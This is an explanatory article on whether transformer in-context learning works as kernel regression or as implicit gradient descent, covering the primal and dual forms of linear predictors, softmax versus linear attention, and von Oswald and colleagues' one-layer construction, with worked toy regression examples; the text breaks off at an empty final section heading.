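# In-context learning as kernel regression or implicit gradient descent

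## What are in-context learning, kernel regression and gradient descent?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A user types a few solved cases and an unsolved one, and the model continues the text with an answer. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate it with this prompt:

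> maison → house, chat → cat, chien →

The right continuation is "dog". No instruction mentions French or translation, so the model has only the examples to go on.

The term "in-context learning" entered common use with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI described in 2020. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically put 10 to 100 examples of a task into GPT-3's prompt without changing its weights. The usual method at the time was fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training the model further on thousands of examples of the new task. Some researchers use "in-context learning" for any benefit that a model draws from a longer prompt. The debate over kernel regression and gradient descent concerns a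 narrower sense, which is prediction from labelled examples in the prompt with the trained weights unchanged.

In machine learning, learning ordinarily means changing weights. But GPT-3 has the same weights after the French lesson as before it, and no trace of the lesson remains once the user clears the prompt. Any adaptation must happen in the temporary numbers that the model computes during a forward pass, the single run from input to output. Perhaps the model had already learned to translate during training, and the examples merely select that skill. Or perhaps the model works out a new rule during the forward pass. Brown and colleagues saw both possibilities and deliberately chose terms that favored neither.

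Translation is a poor place to settle this, because nobody can write down the exact rule that the model ought to find. Researchers therefore turned to regression, the prediction of numbers:

> (1, 0) → 2, (0, 1) → 3, (2, 1) →

If the hidden rule is "twice the first number plus three times the second", the answer is 7. This rule is a linear function, f(x) = w·x, with w = (2, 3). The dot product w·x multiplies each entry of x by the matching entry of w and adds the products. The solved pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the context examples, and (2, 1) is the test input x. Statisticians had methods for such problems long before transformers, and both accounts of in-context learning use those methods.

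### Fitting weights to the examples

One family of methods searches for w. Linear regression picks the weights whose predictions come closest to the labels, with closeness measured by squared error. For n examples, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, use the loss

L(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

which is half the average of the squared misses. A gradient step changes the weights in the direction that lowers this loss most quickly:

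w ← w − (η/n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

Each example moves w along its own input, and moves it further when the current prediction for that example is worse. The learning rate η scales the step. Gradient descent repeats these steps.

In the toy problem, suppose gradient descent starts from w = (0, 0) with η = 1. The first step gives w = (1, 1.5), which predicts 3.5 for the test input. The prediction rises to 5.25 after the second step and 6.125 after the third, and it approaches 7 with further steps. With η = 2, a single step reaches w = (2, 3) exactly, but only because the two example inputs have length one and are perpendicular. On ordinary data, one step gives a rough answer.

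Gradient descent is one route among several to the same place. The weights that minimise squared error solve a system of linear equations, and a computer can solve that system directly. If the labels contain noise, though, the closest fit to the examples is not the best guess at the rule, since it fits the noise as well. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights:

minimise Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖², with solution w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

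The rows of X are the example inputs, y contains the labels, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ridge regression gives smaller weights but a slightly worse fit to the examples. In the toy problem, with λ = 0.25, it produces the weights (1.6, 2.4) and predicts 5.6. The labels here are exact, so shrinking the weights only makes the prediction worse. When the labels are noisy, the right amount of shrinkage gives the best available predictor, as Garg and colleagues point out for their linear problems.

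### Keeping the examples

Methods in the other family "simply store the training examples" instead of finding w, and put off nearly all computation until a new input arrives, as Mitchell's textbook chapter *Instance-Based Learning* describes. Schulte's lecture slides, *Non-parametric Methods*, summarize the contrast as two questions. Fitting weights answers "What's the rule, law, pattern?", and keeping the data answers "What have I seen before that's similar?"

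Answering the second question requires a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), equals one for identical inputs and falls towards zero as the distance between them grows. A larger bandwidth σ makes it fall more slowly. The dot product x·x′ is also a kernel, but unlike the Gaussian kernel it can be negative.

Kernel smoothing, which Nadaraya and Watson each proposed in 1964, predicts with an average of the labels in which similar examples count for more:

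ŷ(x) = Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σⱼ k(x, xⱼ)

Dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one. In the toy problem, a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives the first example a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27, so the prediction is 2.27. No other bandwidth would bring the prediction close to 7, because a weighted average of 2 and 3 cannot exceed 3. Kernel smoothing needs examples near the test input. With enough of them, it converges on the right answer, which *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019) lists as one of its advantages.

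A looser form, the kernel sum Σᵢ aᵢ k(xᵢ, x), doesn't require the weights to sum to one and allows any coefficients aᵢ, including negative ones. Kernel ridge regression is ridge regression written in this form, with coefficients a = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where K is the table of similarities between the context examples. With the dot product as kernel and λ = 0.25, it is the same predictor as before, so it again predicts 5.6 in the toy problem.

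The term "kernel regression" is ambiguous. Some writers use it for kernel smoothing, which can only average the labels it has, and others for a fitted kernel sum, which can predict values outside their range. A method that has found w can discard the examples, keeping only two numbers in the toy problem however long the prompt is, while a kernel method has to keep every example and compare each one with the test input. The division between these two families isn't sharp, though, because ridge regression can be written in either form.

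### Attention, step by step

The transformer is the kind of neural network behind GPT-3 and its successors. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. It works on tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. Each token is represented by a list of numbers that every layer updates. In regression experiments, the tokens can hold the data directly. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) puts each example into one token (xᵢ, yᵢ) and ends the prompt with the token (x, 0), where the zero stands in for the missing label.

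A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part transforms each token separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, so the context examples can influence the prediction for the test input only through attention.

1. The layer multiplies each token's running representation by three trained matrices, which yields a query q, a key k and a value v.
2. It takes the dot product of one token's query with the key of every token and divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. This gives a score sᵢ for each token.
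3. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), which are positive and sum to one.
4. The layer averages the values with these weights, Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, passes the result through one more trained matrix and adds it to the running representation of the token that supplied the query.

The terms "query", "key" and "value" come from databases. As *Learning to Unknot* (2020) explains, an ordinary database finds the one key identical to the query and returns its value, whereas attention replaces the exact match with a degree of similarity. A transformer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, and in a language model a mask stops each token from drawing on later ones. Each later layer repeats the process on the previous layer's output, so it compares representations that may look nothing like the original inputs.

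On the toy problem, one attention head gives the same prediction as kernel smoothing. The query is the test input (2, 1), the keys are the two example inputs, and the values are their labels. If we leave out the division by √d, the scores are 2 and 1, softmax turns them into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 2.27. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) states the general result that softmax attention is kernel smoothing with the kernel exp(q·k/√d). When the keys have equal length, as here, this kernel produces the same weights as a Gaussian one. The idea is older than in-context learning in GPT-3, since *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) credits it to a 2019 paper by Tsai and colleagues. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) stresses that the classical 1964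 estimator takes similarity to be distance between inputs, while attention learns from data which similarities are useful for predicting the labels.

Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so the output is Σᵢ (q·kᵢ)vᵢ. In the toy problem this is 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7. The weights no longer sum to one and may be negative, so the output can fall outside the range of the labels. The single gradient step with η = 2 also gave 7, and this agreement follows from the algebra.

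Katharopoulos and colleagues developed linear attention to make transformers more efficient on long inputs. Their version keeps the weights positive and normalised. Von Oswald and colleagues, and later Zhang and colleagues, use plain dot products, which are much easier to analyse. Their theorems therefore apply to a simplified model, and extending a result about linear attention to the softmax attention of a standard transformer requires separate evidence.

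### A transformer trained on random regression problems

Most of the evidence comes from an experimental setting that Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022. They trained a small transformer from scratch only on regression prompts, instead of studying a language model. For each prompt, they drew a new random weight vector w and random inputs xᵢ with 20 entries each, and computed the labels as w·xᵢ. The model had to predict each label from the pairs before it. The transformer had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and was trained on 64 new prompts at each of 500,000 steps, or about 32 million linear functions in all. They then froze the model and tested it on functions that had not appeared in training.

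The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 context examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Least squares, the best possible method for noiseless problems of this kind, reaches zero error at 20 examples because 20 exact equations determine 20 unknown weights. The transformer's error was close to that of least squares at every prompt length.

Garg and colleagues' results suggest that the model did not simply memorise its training problems. They calculated that even the best match among the 32 million weight vectors from training would leave an error of around 0.2, hundreds of times larger than the model's actual error. They also trained a model on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, where the best match would leave an error of about 0.5, and it still did about as well as the original.

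Another possibility is that the model finds the context examples most similar to the test input and copies their labels. To test this, the team gave each coordinate a fixed sign across all the context inputs, so that the examples sat in one corner of the space and the test input almost always sat in another. The error rose to 0.062 with 20 examples and 0.004 with 40, still far below that of a nearest-neighbour method. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't search for neighbours among the raw inputs, but later layers might still make useful comparisons between representations that earlier layers have transformed.

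The match with least squares also has limits. When Garg and colleagues tripled the size of the inputs, the error at 40 examples jumped to 0.58, though this change would not affect exact least squares. Tripling the weight vector instead gave an error of only 0.028. The procedure the model had learned was reliable mainly on inputs like those it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues later proved that a single layer of linear attention similarly fails when the distribution of the inputs changes. They found that larger softmax transformers handled such changes better, especially after training on varied inputs.

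The procedure also depends on what the training problems have in common. Garg and colleagues trained another model on rules in which only 3 of the 20 entries mattered, and its error fell well below that of plain least squares, close to that of a method designed for such sparse rules. A model trained on small decision trees reached an error of 0.12 with 100 examples, compared with 0.62 for the standard program XGBoost, or 0.31 when XGBoost's inputs were reduced to their signs. These errors measure performance, and two quite different internal procedures could produce the same errors. Garg and colleagues also left open how far the results apply to large language models.

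### The two descriptions

In the retrieval description, the model compares the test input with the items it holds and combines their labels or other contents. Starting from this view, Miftachov and colleagues replaced the final stage of a model for tabular data with explicit kernel smoothing. Each prediction is then a weighted average of known labels, and users can see which cases it depends on. The retrieval description fits how attention works, with one comparison per example, and needs no hidden quantity beyond the similarity weights. Its simplest version does not easily explain the toy problem, where the answer lies outside the range of the labels, so its defenders have to appeal to general kernel sums or to the work of earlier layers.

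In the learning description, the model fits a smaller model to the context examples and applies it to the test input. The smaller model's weights are implicit, meaning that they exist only during the forward pass. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that the forward pass uses gradients to optimise a loss built from the context examples. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to language models and called in-context learning a kind of implicit fine-tuning. The learning description easily explains how a model can go beyond the labels it was given, but it needs evidence that the implicit weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their results on simplified transformers to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

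Zhang and colleagues remark that in-context learning looks on the surface like any standard learning algorithm, because it takes in a dataset and produces predictions. The word "learning" doesn't distinguish the two either, since Mitchell applies it even to methods that only store examples.

People care which description is right because kernel regression makes in-context learning sound like looking things up, while gradient descent makes it sound like working out a rule. Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by finding each reply in an enormous stored list. Anyone who thinks that machine isn't intelligent has a reason to ask whether a language model is looking things up or working out a rule.

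## How can one attention sum be both a lookup and a gradient step?

On the toy problem with the hidden rule (2, 3), linear attention and a single gradient step both predicted 7. They matched because a gradient step that starts from zero weights always makes a prediction that is an attention sum over the context examples. A few lines of algebra show why.

With w = 0, the small model predicts 0 for every example, so it misses example i by the whole of yᵢ. The gradient step on the squared-error loss then reduces to

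w = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

Each example adds its own input to the weights, multiplied by its label. To predict the label of the test input x, we take the dot product of x with these weights:

ŷ = w·x = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The right-hand side no longer contains the weight vector. It takes the dot product of x with each example input, multiplies it by that example's label, and adds up the results. Linear attention computes Σᵢ (q·kᵢ)vᵢ, which is the same sum when the query is x, the keys are the inputs xᵢ and the values are the labels yᵢ. Only the constant η/n is missing, and the layer's trained matrices can supply it. Von Oswald and colleagues showed this by writing out a suitable set of matrices.

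Mathematicians call the predictor written with a weight vector the primal form, and the same predictor written as a sum over stored examples the dual form. The learning description of in-context learning uses the primal form, and the retrieval description uses the dual form.

### The order of multiplication

A new toy problem makes the two forms easier to compare:

> (1, 0) → 2, (1, 1) → 3, (1, 2) →

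The weights (2, 1) fit both examples exactly and give 4 for the test input. The example inputs are not perpendicular this time, so each example gives some information about the other. We take η = 1 and start from zero.

In the primal form, we first multiply each input by its label and average the results. This gives w = ½[2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1)] = (2.5, 1.5). The prediction is then 2.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 5.5.

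In the dual form, we compare the test input with the two example inputs, which gives scores of 1 and 3. We multiply each label by its score, add the products and halve the sum, which gives ½[1 × 2 + 3 × 3] = 5.5. Both calculations give this same answer, which is too high because one gradient step gives only a rough fit.

In matrix notation, the two computations differ only in where the brackets go. If the keys are the columns of K and the values are the columns of V, linear attention computes VKᵀq. We can multiply V by Kᵀ first, which gives the row (5, 3), twice the weights found above, or multiply Kᵀ by q first, which gives the scores 1 and 3. Matrix multiplication is associative, so (VKᵀ)q and V(Kᵀq) both equal 11, or 5.5 after halving.

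A programmer can implement linear attention with either order of multiplication, using the same trained weights. The order affects speed and memory, which is why Katharopoulos and colleagues moved the brackets in their efficient transformer, but the output is the same apart from rounding. If lookup and learning differed only in this order, editing one line of code would turn one into the other.

The equality also extends beyond straight-line rules. Suppose some function φ turns each input into a list of features, and the small model fits weights to the features instead of the raw inputs. One gradient step from zero then predicts

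ŷ = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x), where k(xᵢ, x) = φ(xᵢ)·φ(x)

For inputs with two entries, the features (a², √2ab, b²) of an input (a, b) give the kernel k(x, x′) = (x·x′)². In the toy problem, this kernel turns the scores 1 and 3 into 1 and 9. The prediction becomes 14.5 whether we fit three feature weights or add up two kernel scores. In a transformer, the feed-forward part can compute φ. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that a feed-forward part followed by one linear attention layer can take a gradient step on transformed inputs, so training can shape the kernel too.

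### Ridge regression in both forms

Ridge regression has a primal and a dual form too, but its dual coefficients take more work to find. At the ridge weights, the gradient of the squared misses plus the penalty is zero, which means that

λw = Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)xᵢ

The weights are therefore a weighted sum of the example inputs, w = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ, where each coefficient aᵢ is the miss on example i divided by λ. Substituting this sum back into the misses gives (K + λI)a = y, where K now stands for the matrix of dot products between the example inputs. Solving for a gives the coefficients of kernel ridge regression.

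With λ = 1, the toy problem has ridge weights (1.4, 0.8). These weights predict 1.4 and 2.2 for the two examples, and the errors, 0.6 and 0.8, are the dual coefficients. For the test input, the primal form gives 1.4 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.0, and the dual form gives the same prediction, 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0.

Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1998), in *Ridge Regression Learning Algorithm in Dual Variables*, used the dual form to fit curved functions by fitting a linear function in a space with very many features. With a kernel, they did not have to handle the features one by one.

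One gradient step and ridge regression both produce kernel sums, but in ridge regression each example's coefficient depends on the whole prompt, because the method accounts for the overlap between examples. Suppose the first label changes from 2 to 7 and everything else stays the same. After one gradient step, the second example still contributes ½ × 3 × 3 = 4.5 to the prediction. In ridge regression, the coefficients change from (0.6, 0.8) to (3.6, −0.2), so the second example now lowers the prediction.

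A single attention sum with the labels as values makes no such correction, because it compares the examples only with the test input and not with each other. Its prediction is close to ridge regression's only when the penalty λ is large, since (K + λI)⁻¹y is then nearly y/λ. With λ = 100, ridge regression predicts 0.107 in the toy problem, and a gradient step with η = n/λ = 0.02 predicts 0.110.

In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) claim that a single linear attention layer gives the same predictor as kernel ridge regression. Part of their proposition, the equivalence between ridge regression and its kernel form, is standard, as they acknowledge. The part about attention assumes either that a linear output is trained on top of fixed attention features or that the network's output changes almost linearly with its weights during training. Neither assumption describes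 an ordinary forward pass through one frozen layer. With the inputs as keys and the labels as values, such a layer gives 5.5 in the toy problem, while ridge regression gives 3.0. Yao and colleagues also exclude nonlinear output stages and losses other than squared error, because both would change the kernel.

### An equality from 1964

The algebra is much older than transformers. In the 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, a machine that sorts patterns into classes by adjusting weights. Soviet researchers were working on a method that looked different, in which every known example exerts an influence on new cases. They called this influence a potential function, an early version of what is now called a kernel. Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964), in *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition*, proved that the perceptron is one way of carrying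 out this method. Their proofs that the potential function method finishes learning in a finite number of steps therefore also applied to the perceptron.

Almost thirty years later, many people still regarded the two approaches as distinct. In 1992, Guyon, Boser and Vapnik's *Automatic Capacity Tuning of Very Large VC-dimension Classifiers* used Hebb's rule, a simple learning rule, to explain how they are connected. For patterns with labels of +1 or −1, the rule sets the weights to the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. This is the first gradient step from zero with η = 1, although Hebb's rule is not defined in terms of a loss or a gradient. Substituting these weights into the classifier turns it into a kernel sum. The paper calls the weight form and the kernel sum "dual representations of the same decision function".

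More generally, a training method has a dual form if its final weights are a sum of the training examples' features, each multiplied by some coefficient. In the other direction, a kernel has a primal form if it equals a dot product of features, possibly infinitely many. Gradient descent from zero on squared error meets the first condition after any number of steps, because every step adds multiples of the example inputs.

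The dual form let them train a classifier without computing each of its weights. One of their classifiers for handwritten digits combined the pixels of a small image in groups of up to four, which required about four billion weights. They trained it on 7,300 images, so the dual form needed only 7,300 coefficients. The classifier misread 4.9% of the test images, compared with 5.1% for a neural network trained on the same data.

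### Training data as a store of keys and values

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) give the modern version, in the language of attention, in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*. They credit the mathematics to Aizerman and colleagues and claim none of it as new. Their Proposition 1 states that two systems are equivalent. The first is a linear layer with weight matrix W = Σₜ vₜkₜᵀ, which outputs Wx. The second stores the pairs (kₜ, vₜ) and applies linear attention to them with x as the query.

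Irie and colleagues call systems "equivalent" when the outputs are equal for every input. They deliberately ignore how much computation each system needs, and they place no condition on the steps between input and output. The proposition therefore can't establish what happens inside a network that produces those outputs.

The attention version isn't unique either, as Irie and colleagues remark. In the toy problem, the weights (2.5, 1.5) come from two context examples with labels 2 and 3. We would get the same predictor from a store with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values 2.5 and 1.5, or from a store with the single key (2.5, 1.5) and the value 1. All three stores give 5.5 for the test input and agree on every other input. The outputs of a linear predictor therefore determine its weights but not the stored examples. Irie and colleagues prefer the version that keeps the actual training examples,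 because it lets us trace a prediction back to them.

Their own subject was ordinary training, where the weights do change. A layer trained by gradient descent has the weights

W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜxₜᵀ

where W₀ is its starting matrix, xₜ is an input that it received during training and eₜ is the error signal for that input, including the learning rate. Its output for a new input is W₀x plus linear attention over the entire training history. For in-context learning, we replace the training history with the context examples, and the layer's weights with the implicit weights.

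Irie and colleagues examined this history by training a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and recording every input to each layer. After 3,000 updates on 128 images each, every layer had 384,000 stored items, and the network classified 97% of the test images correctly. For each test image, they added up the attention weights on the training images of each digit. In the last layer, the digit with the largest total matched the network's answer for 84.7% of the images it classified correctly, but for only 60.1% of those it got wrong. The totals are an imperfect guide to the network's answer because they leave out the error signals, which the exact formula uses as values.

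The researchers also trained a small, older type of language model, a recurrent one, on Wikipedia articles. When they gave it a sentence about the role of a warship, the training passages with the largest attention weights came from articles on other warships and had a similar structure. These passages did not include a similarly structured sentence about the singer Nina Simone.

The primal and dual forms can both be informative about the same predictor. In a further experiment, Irie and colleagues trained a network on digits and then on photographs of clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. In the primal form, the natural explanation is that the later updates overwrote what the weights had learned about digits. In the dual form, every training digit is still stored, but a test digit also matches many of the clothing images, whose error signals push the output towards the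 wrong answer. Removing the clothing items from the sum would restore the earlier accuracy. Both explanations are correct, and the dual form also shows which training items cause the errors.

### Where the equality stops

The exact match between a gradient step and a sum over the labels depends on starting from zero. With other starting weights w₀, one step gives

ŷ = w₀·x + (η/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w₀·xᵢ)(xᵢ·x)

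The values are now the errors of the starting weights, and the prediction includes a term that doesn't come from the examples. If w₀ = (1, 1) in the toy problem, that term contributes 3 and the attention sum contributes 2, for a prediction of 5. This calculation is no longer a plain lookup of labels, but a layer can still perform it if its trained matrices contain w₀.

In the toy problem, the first gradient step gives dual coefficients of 1 and 1.5, in proportion to the labels 2 and 3. A second step changes them to 0.75 and 1, which are no longer in that proportion, and lowers the prediction from 5.5 to 3.75. The prediction is still a kernel sum, but finding its coefficients requires comparing the examples with each other. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore argue that the kernel view of in-context learning is limited and comes from looking at a single layer, since deeper transformers can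 correct the labels from one layer to the next.

Softmax is the most important exception because standard transformers use it. They apply it after comparing the keys with the query and before averaging the values, so we can't move the brackets and multiply V by Kᵀ first. In the toy problem, softmax turns the scores 1 and 3 into weights of 0.12 and 0.88, so the output is 2.88 instead of 5.5.

The exponential in softmax alone doesn't prevent attention from taking a gradient step. The kernel exp(x·x′) equals a dot product of two infinite-dimensional feature vectors, so a sum of labels weighted by this kernel is still one gradient step from zero weights. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proves a similar result for classification, where the small model outputs a probability for each class. An attention layer with any such kernel can take one gradient step in feature space, even if that space has infinitely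 many dimensions.

Dividing by the total breaks the equality. We can write softmax attention as a gradient step with the learning rate η = n / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·x), but this rate depends on the test input. In the toy problem, it is 0.09 for the test input (1, 2) and 0.37 for (1, 0). Gradient descent fixes its learning rate before the test input arrives and produces one set of weights for all test inputs.

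The same division causes some confusion over names. In an appendix, von Oswald and colleagues call the undivided sum Σᵢ yᵢk(xᵢ, x) kernel smoothing and cite Nadaraya and Watson, whose estimator divides by the total weight. With the dot product as kernel, that estimator would give (1 × 2 + 3 × 3)/4 = 2.75 in the toy problem. If we double the test input to (2, 4), the gradient step's prediction doubles to 11 because it is linear in the input, while the divided sum stays at 2.75. For the test input (1, −2), the scores are 1 and −1, so the estimator would divide by zero, while the gradient step gives −0.5. "Kernel sum" is therefore a safer name for what linear attention computes. Von Oswald and colleagues also extend their statement to softmax attention, whose output is kernel smoothing but no longer a gradient step with a fixed learning rate.

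Softmax attention can come close to a gradient step. When the scores s are small, exp(s) is roughly 1 + s, as von Oswald and colleagues note, so the softmax weights have a linear part and a constant part. The constant part pulls the prediction towards the plain average of the labels. A second attention head can subtract most of it if the two heads' softmax denominators are nearly equal.

Softmax attention can also match a gradient step when the prompt is very long. Suppose the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix C, and the labels are w*·xᵢ. In a very long prompt, weighting the examples by exp(xᵢ·x) has the same effect as shifting the mean of the inputs from zero to Cx, so the weighted average of the labels approaches w*·Cx. One gradient step from zero with η = 1, on the average loss over the whole distribution, gives the weights Cw* and therefore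 the same prediction. Dividing by the total weight keeps attention's prediction within the range of the prompt's labels, but this doesn't prevent the match, because Gaussian labels are unbounded and a long enough prompt contains labels beyond any given value.

*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) proves a related theorem, in which the output of a softmax head approaches the prediction of such a gradient step multiplied by a positive factor. The paper concludes that a softmax head "is a single step" of gradient descent, which is too strong in general because the factor can vary with the query. The theorem guarantees that the two outputs point in the same direction, which means only that they have the same sign when the label is a single number. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses the long-prompt limit to study training by comparing a softmax layer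 trained on finite prompts with a linear layer trained on infinitely long ones.

Theorists still often avoid the problem by leaving softmax out. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) replaces it with linear attention and merges the query and key matrices into one to simplify the analysis. Such results apply most reliably to softmax models when prompts are long. The 10 to 100 examples in a typical GPT-3 prompt may be too few for the long-prompt limit to be a good approximation.

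## Does training lead a single attention layer to take a gradient step?

A linear attention layer can take a gradient step if someone sets its matrices to do so. In practice, training sets the matrices, and we can't tell from the algebra what they will be. By the end of 2022, researchers had more than one way of building gradient descent into a transformer. One construction spread a single step over several layers, and von Oswald and colleagues remarked that it wasn't clear whether training would ever produce it. Their own construction fits in one layer, so they could train such a layer and compare its matrices with those in the construction.

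### The layer built by hand

Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues gives the matrices for tokens of the form (x, y). In the table, semicolons separate the rows of a matrix, I is the identity matrix, and w₀ is the small model's initial weight vector.

| Matrix | Entries | Effect on a token (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Key and query | [I 0; 0 0] | keeps x and replaces the label with 0 |
| Value | [0 0; w₀ −1] | removes x and puts w₀·x − y in the label's place |
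| Projection | (η/n) I | multiplies the result by η/n |

We can follow the test token through this layer in the toy problem (1, 0) → 2, (1, 1) → 3, (1, 2) →, with w₀ = (0, 0) and η = 1.

1. The test token is (1, 2, 0), and its query is also (1, 2, 0).
2. The context tokens (1, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 3) have the keys (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) and the values (0, 0, −2) and (0, 0, −3).
3. The dot products of the query with the keys are 1 and 3.
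4. Multiplying the values by these scores and adding them gives (0, 0, −11), which the projection matrix halves to (0, 0, −5.5).
5. The layer adds this to the test token, which becomes (1, 2, −5.5).
6. The readout multiplies the last entry by −1, so the prediction is 5.5, the same as after one gradient step.

The minus sign arises because the layer treats the test token like the context tokens, subtracting its prediction from each token's label. The new weights (2.5, 1.5) predict 2.5 and 4 for the context tokens, so their labels change from 2 and 3 to −0.5 and −1. These are the errors left after the gradient step, and a further layer could take another step by working on them. The test token's label starts at 0, so the subtraction leaves −5.5, and the readout has to reverse the sign.

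If w₀ isn't zero, the test token has to start with −w₀·x in place of the 0. The construction also leaves the test token out of the keys and values, so only the context examples affect the step. With w₀ = 0, leaving it out makes no difference because the test token's value is zero.

Other matrices can produce the same output as the construction, because the output depends only on the product of the key and query matrices and on the product of the projection and value matrices. Doubling one product and halving the other leaves the output unchanged, so comparing trained weights with the construction requires correcting for scale first.

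### What training found

In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on random regression problems. Each prompt had 10 context examples with 10 entries per input. They drew each entry uniformly from between −1 and 1, drew the hidden weight vector from a normal distribution, and added no noise to the labels. The layer received new problems at every training step, and the training loss was only its error on the test input. For comparison, they took one gradient step from zero weights, with the learning rate that worked best on average over 10,000 problems.

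They compared the trained layer with the gradient step on 10,000 further problems and repeated the training with five random seeds. They measured the difference between the two predictions and the difference between their sensitivities, meaning how much each prediction changes when the test input changes slightly. Because a linear attention layer's prediction is linear in the test input, its sensitivity is the implicit weight vector itself. The trained layer and the gradient step had the same loss, and their predictions and sensitivities matched almost perfectly.

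In this setting, one gradient step with the best learning rate still leaves about half the error of always predicting zero, while least squares would make no error. The trained layer made the same large errors as the gradient step, so their match isn't simply a result of both being accurate.

Two different algorithms could still produce the same predictions, as von Oswald and colleagues acknowledged, so they also compared the weights. After correcting for scale, they averaged the trained matrices with the constructed ones. The averaged layer had the same loss as the two originals, whereas averaging two networks that work differently usually gives a network that performs badly. The trained matrices also looked like the constructed ones when plotted. Similar weights are much more direct evidence than matching error curves. However, a single linear layer has few ways of producing a given set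 of predictions, so the match in weights is less surprising once the predictions agree.

The team then tested the layer outside its training conditions. They widened or narrowed the input range, rescaled the hidden weight vector, and drew inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. The layer's loss still matched that of the gradient step, even on larger inputs, where both losses rose quickly. A learning rate tuned for inputs between −1 and 1 is too high for larger ones, and the trained layer's step was too large in the same way.

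They also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had only learned to make one update. Without adjustment, both the layer and gradient descent soon diverged, because a learning rate chosen for a single step is too large for many steps. When they multiplied every update by 0.75, both methods steadily reduced the loss over 50 repetitions. Gradient descent was slightly less sensitive to the choice of multiplier.

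With some random seeds, the training loss barely changed for a long time and then fell suddenly to the loss that a gradient step achieves. Adding a second attention head removed these delays. The layer also needed enough variety in its training problems to match gradient descent. When training reused a fixed set of problems, the match failed if the set was very small but was almost perfect if it had more than 2,048.

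### Why the layer settles on a gradient step

Three groups proved in 2023 that these results did not depend on one particular training run. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) showed that one linear attention layer achieves its lowest possible average error on random linear problems by taking a gradient step. Zhang and colleagues independently found the same optimum, and *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proved a similar result for noisy labels. All three assume normally distributed inputs. The plain gradient step is optimal when the inputs vary equally in every direction, and otherwise the best layer also rescales the step.

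The proof by Mahankali and colleagues explains why training leads to a gradient step. They first show that the layer's average error equals a constant plus the average squared distance between its implicit weights and the weights of ridge regression, with λ set to the variance of the noise. Ridge regression is the best possible predictor for these problems, so training pushes the layer towards it. But computing the ridge regression weights requires inverting a matrix built from the inputs, which a single linear attention layer cannot do because its implicit weights can only be a linear or quadratic function of the inputs.

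A single linear attention layer can only approximate ridge regression, and symmetry determines the best approximation. Rotating all the inputs doesn't change the distribution of training problems, so the best layer weights all directions equally. Reversing the sign of every label doesn't change the distribution either, which eliminates terms with an even power of the labels. The best layer therefore predicts with the weights η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, which are the weights after one gradient step from zero.

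Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the linear rule with nonlinear ones, such as neural networks with random weights. The best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression problem, possibly with a different learning rate, as long as the distribution of rules has the same two symmetries. They suggest that the architecture prevents the layer from using more complex structure in the labels. On this evidence, the layer takes a gradient step mainly because a single linear attention layer can compute so little, and the result doesn't show that transformers in general tend to implement gradient descent.

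Training could in principle get stuck before it reaches the best weights, because the loss isn't convex. Zhang and colleagues proved that this doesn't happen in their setting. They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the average loss over infinitely many prompts. The key part of the proof is an inequality showing that the gradient can't vanish while the loss is above its minimum. The theorem requires small starting weights of a particular form, and they left other starting points to future work.

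These theorems establish which predictor training finds, and von Oswald and colleagues' experiment shows the same result in practice. Because that predictor is also a kernel sum over the context examples, neither the theorems nor the experiment favours the learning description over the retrieval description.

### The learned preconditioner

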